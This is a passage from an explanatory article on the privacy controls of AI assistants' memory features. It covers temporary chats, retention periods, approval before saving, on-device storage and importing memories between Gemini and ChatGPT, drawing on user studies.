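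Finally, an editing page helps only users who know the memory exists, and most of the ChatGPT users surveyed in spring 2025 did not know. Asking the assistant directly is a poor substitute. Ellis found that Gemini's answers about what it remembered were inconsistent and often incomplete.

### Temporary chats and expiry

A temporary chat keeps a whole conversation out of the assistant's memory of the user. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them, though human reviewers may see them for safety reasons. If the user sends feedback about a conversation, Google can keep both for up to three years.

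A temporary chat comes closest of all the controls to removing everything at once, since it normally leaves no saved chat or memory to draw conclusions from later. It doesn't stop the model from making inferences during the conversation, though some users will want it to. The user's main burden is having to choose a temporary chat in advance. A conversation about back pain can turn into one about depression after ten minutes, and by then an ordinary chat has already saved the first part. Since people are only slightly better than chance at telling what a text reveals, they will also start ordinary chats that they would have made temporary if they had known what those chats would reveal. Temporary chats also lose useful facts, so a patient who mentions a drug allergy in one will have to mention it again.

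Expiry deletes data without requiring the user to decide each time. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. A shorter period leaves less for a breach to expose and fewer outdated facts to spoil answers. But expiry depends only on age, so it deletes a user's allergy along with their holiday plans. Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted a fact needed for one task to expire when that task was over.

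Google keeps the standing instructions that users write for Gemini until they delete them. A user could therefore put the few facts that should last, such as the allergy, in a short self-description and set everything else to expire after three months. This takes a few minutes, and the user would have to remember to update the description.

Like manual deletion, automatic expiry may not remove every copy of a chat. If a reviewer has seen the chat, Google can keep that copy for up to three years, even when the user has chosen three months. Google first disconnects the copy from the user's account. This protects against a casual search by name, but the hospital worker's transcript shows how much a conversation can reveal without a name.

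### Asking before saving

An assistant could also ask for approval before it saves anything. Users could then catch mistakes such as "User likes Nirvana" before they affected an answer, and would learn that the assistant has a memory. One objection is that users would have to deal with constant requests.

Dash and colleagues' data suggest that approving each memory would take modest effort in total. Participants with memories had about 32 entries each. In an earlier study, paid workers took a median of five seconds to answer a simple question. If each approval took as long, approving all the entries would take less than three minutes, spread over months of use. The interruptions might bother people more than the lost time, since ChatGPT saved something about once every 11 messages in the conversations where it saved anything.

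Asking only about sensitive entries would be much less disruptive. If 7% of entries contain special-category data, the average user would see about two requests. However, the assistant would have to recognise those entries reliably, and GPT-4o's labels often differed from the researchers'. Newer memory systems that continually rewrite a summary don't produce separate entries to approve, so they would need to present changes in a batch.

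A more basic limit of approval is that rejecting "has sciatica" keeps it out of the memory but not out of the chat, where a later process can find it again. To make the rejection last, the system has to record it, and that record must contain the fact or something close to it. This may be unavoidable, and it might explain the trace that Ellis found.

The case for approval is stronger when information leaves the company. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were least comfortable with outside tools, and some wanted to check each action. Google lets users decide how often Gemini asks permission before it acts, with choices from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that approving every action could become an impossible burden, but someone who picks "Always allow" to avoid the interruptions gives up most of the protection.

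### Keeping memory on the user's device

If the profile is stored on the user's phone or computer, a breach of the company's servers won't expose the whole profile. The user can also delete it without trusting the company to do so. But the user has to back it up, move it to new devices and protect it from anyone else who uses the same devices.

Even if the profile is stored on the user's device, software has to send the relevant entries to the company with each request, unless the model also runs on the device. Over a year, the company could receive most of the profile in pieces, and if it keeps the chats, deleting the local profile won't delete them. Local storage therefore needs to be combined with short retention by the company.

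A filter on the user's device could remove sensitive details from each request before it is sent. The small filter tested earlier missed more than a quarter of sensitive statements. The models that Dash and colleagues used to rewrite requests have 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is too many for most phones. On-device filters may get better as small models improve.

### Moving memory between companies

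Someone with two years of history in one assistant may put up with a worse product rather than start again. Importing memory makes it easier to leave. PPC Land's *gemini brings memories and chat import to uk users* distinguishes Gemini's two import methods, a pasted summary and the full chat history.

Pasting a summary takes a little more work than it needs to, but it lets users read the plain text and remove whatever they like before the new company sees it, an advantage Google doesn't advertise. Few people will have a better chance to correct their profile. Transferring the full history skips this step, carries over every old mistake, and gives the new company data for new inferences.

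A summary can also make a guess look more certain than it is. If the old assistant inferred that the user likes Nirvana, its summary may list Nirvana among their favourite bands. Google describes imported memories as "the same key facts you've shared with other apps", but about a quarter of ChatGPT's memory entries went beyond what users had said. The new assistant has no earlier chats to check them against. It would help if the summary marked which entries the user stated and which the old assistant inferred.

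Importing chats also creates a second copy. Users can delete imported chats from Gemini, but that doesn't affect the originals, and the old company has no reason to delete those just because a customer has copied them. A person who switches assistants for privacy and imports their chats, but deletes nothing, ends up with two companies holding their history.
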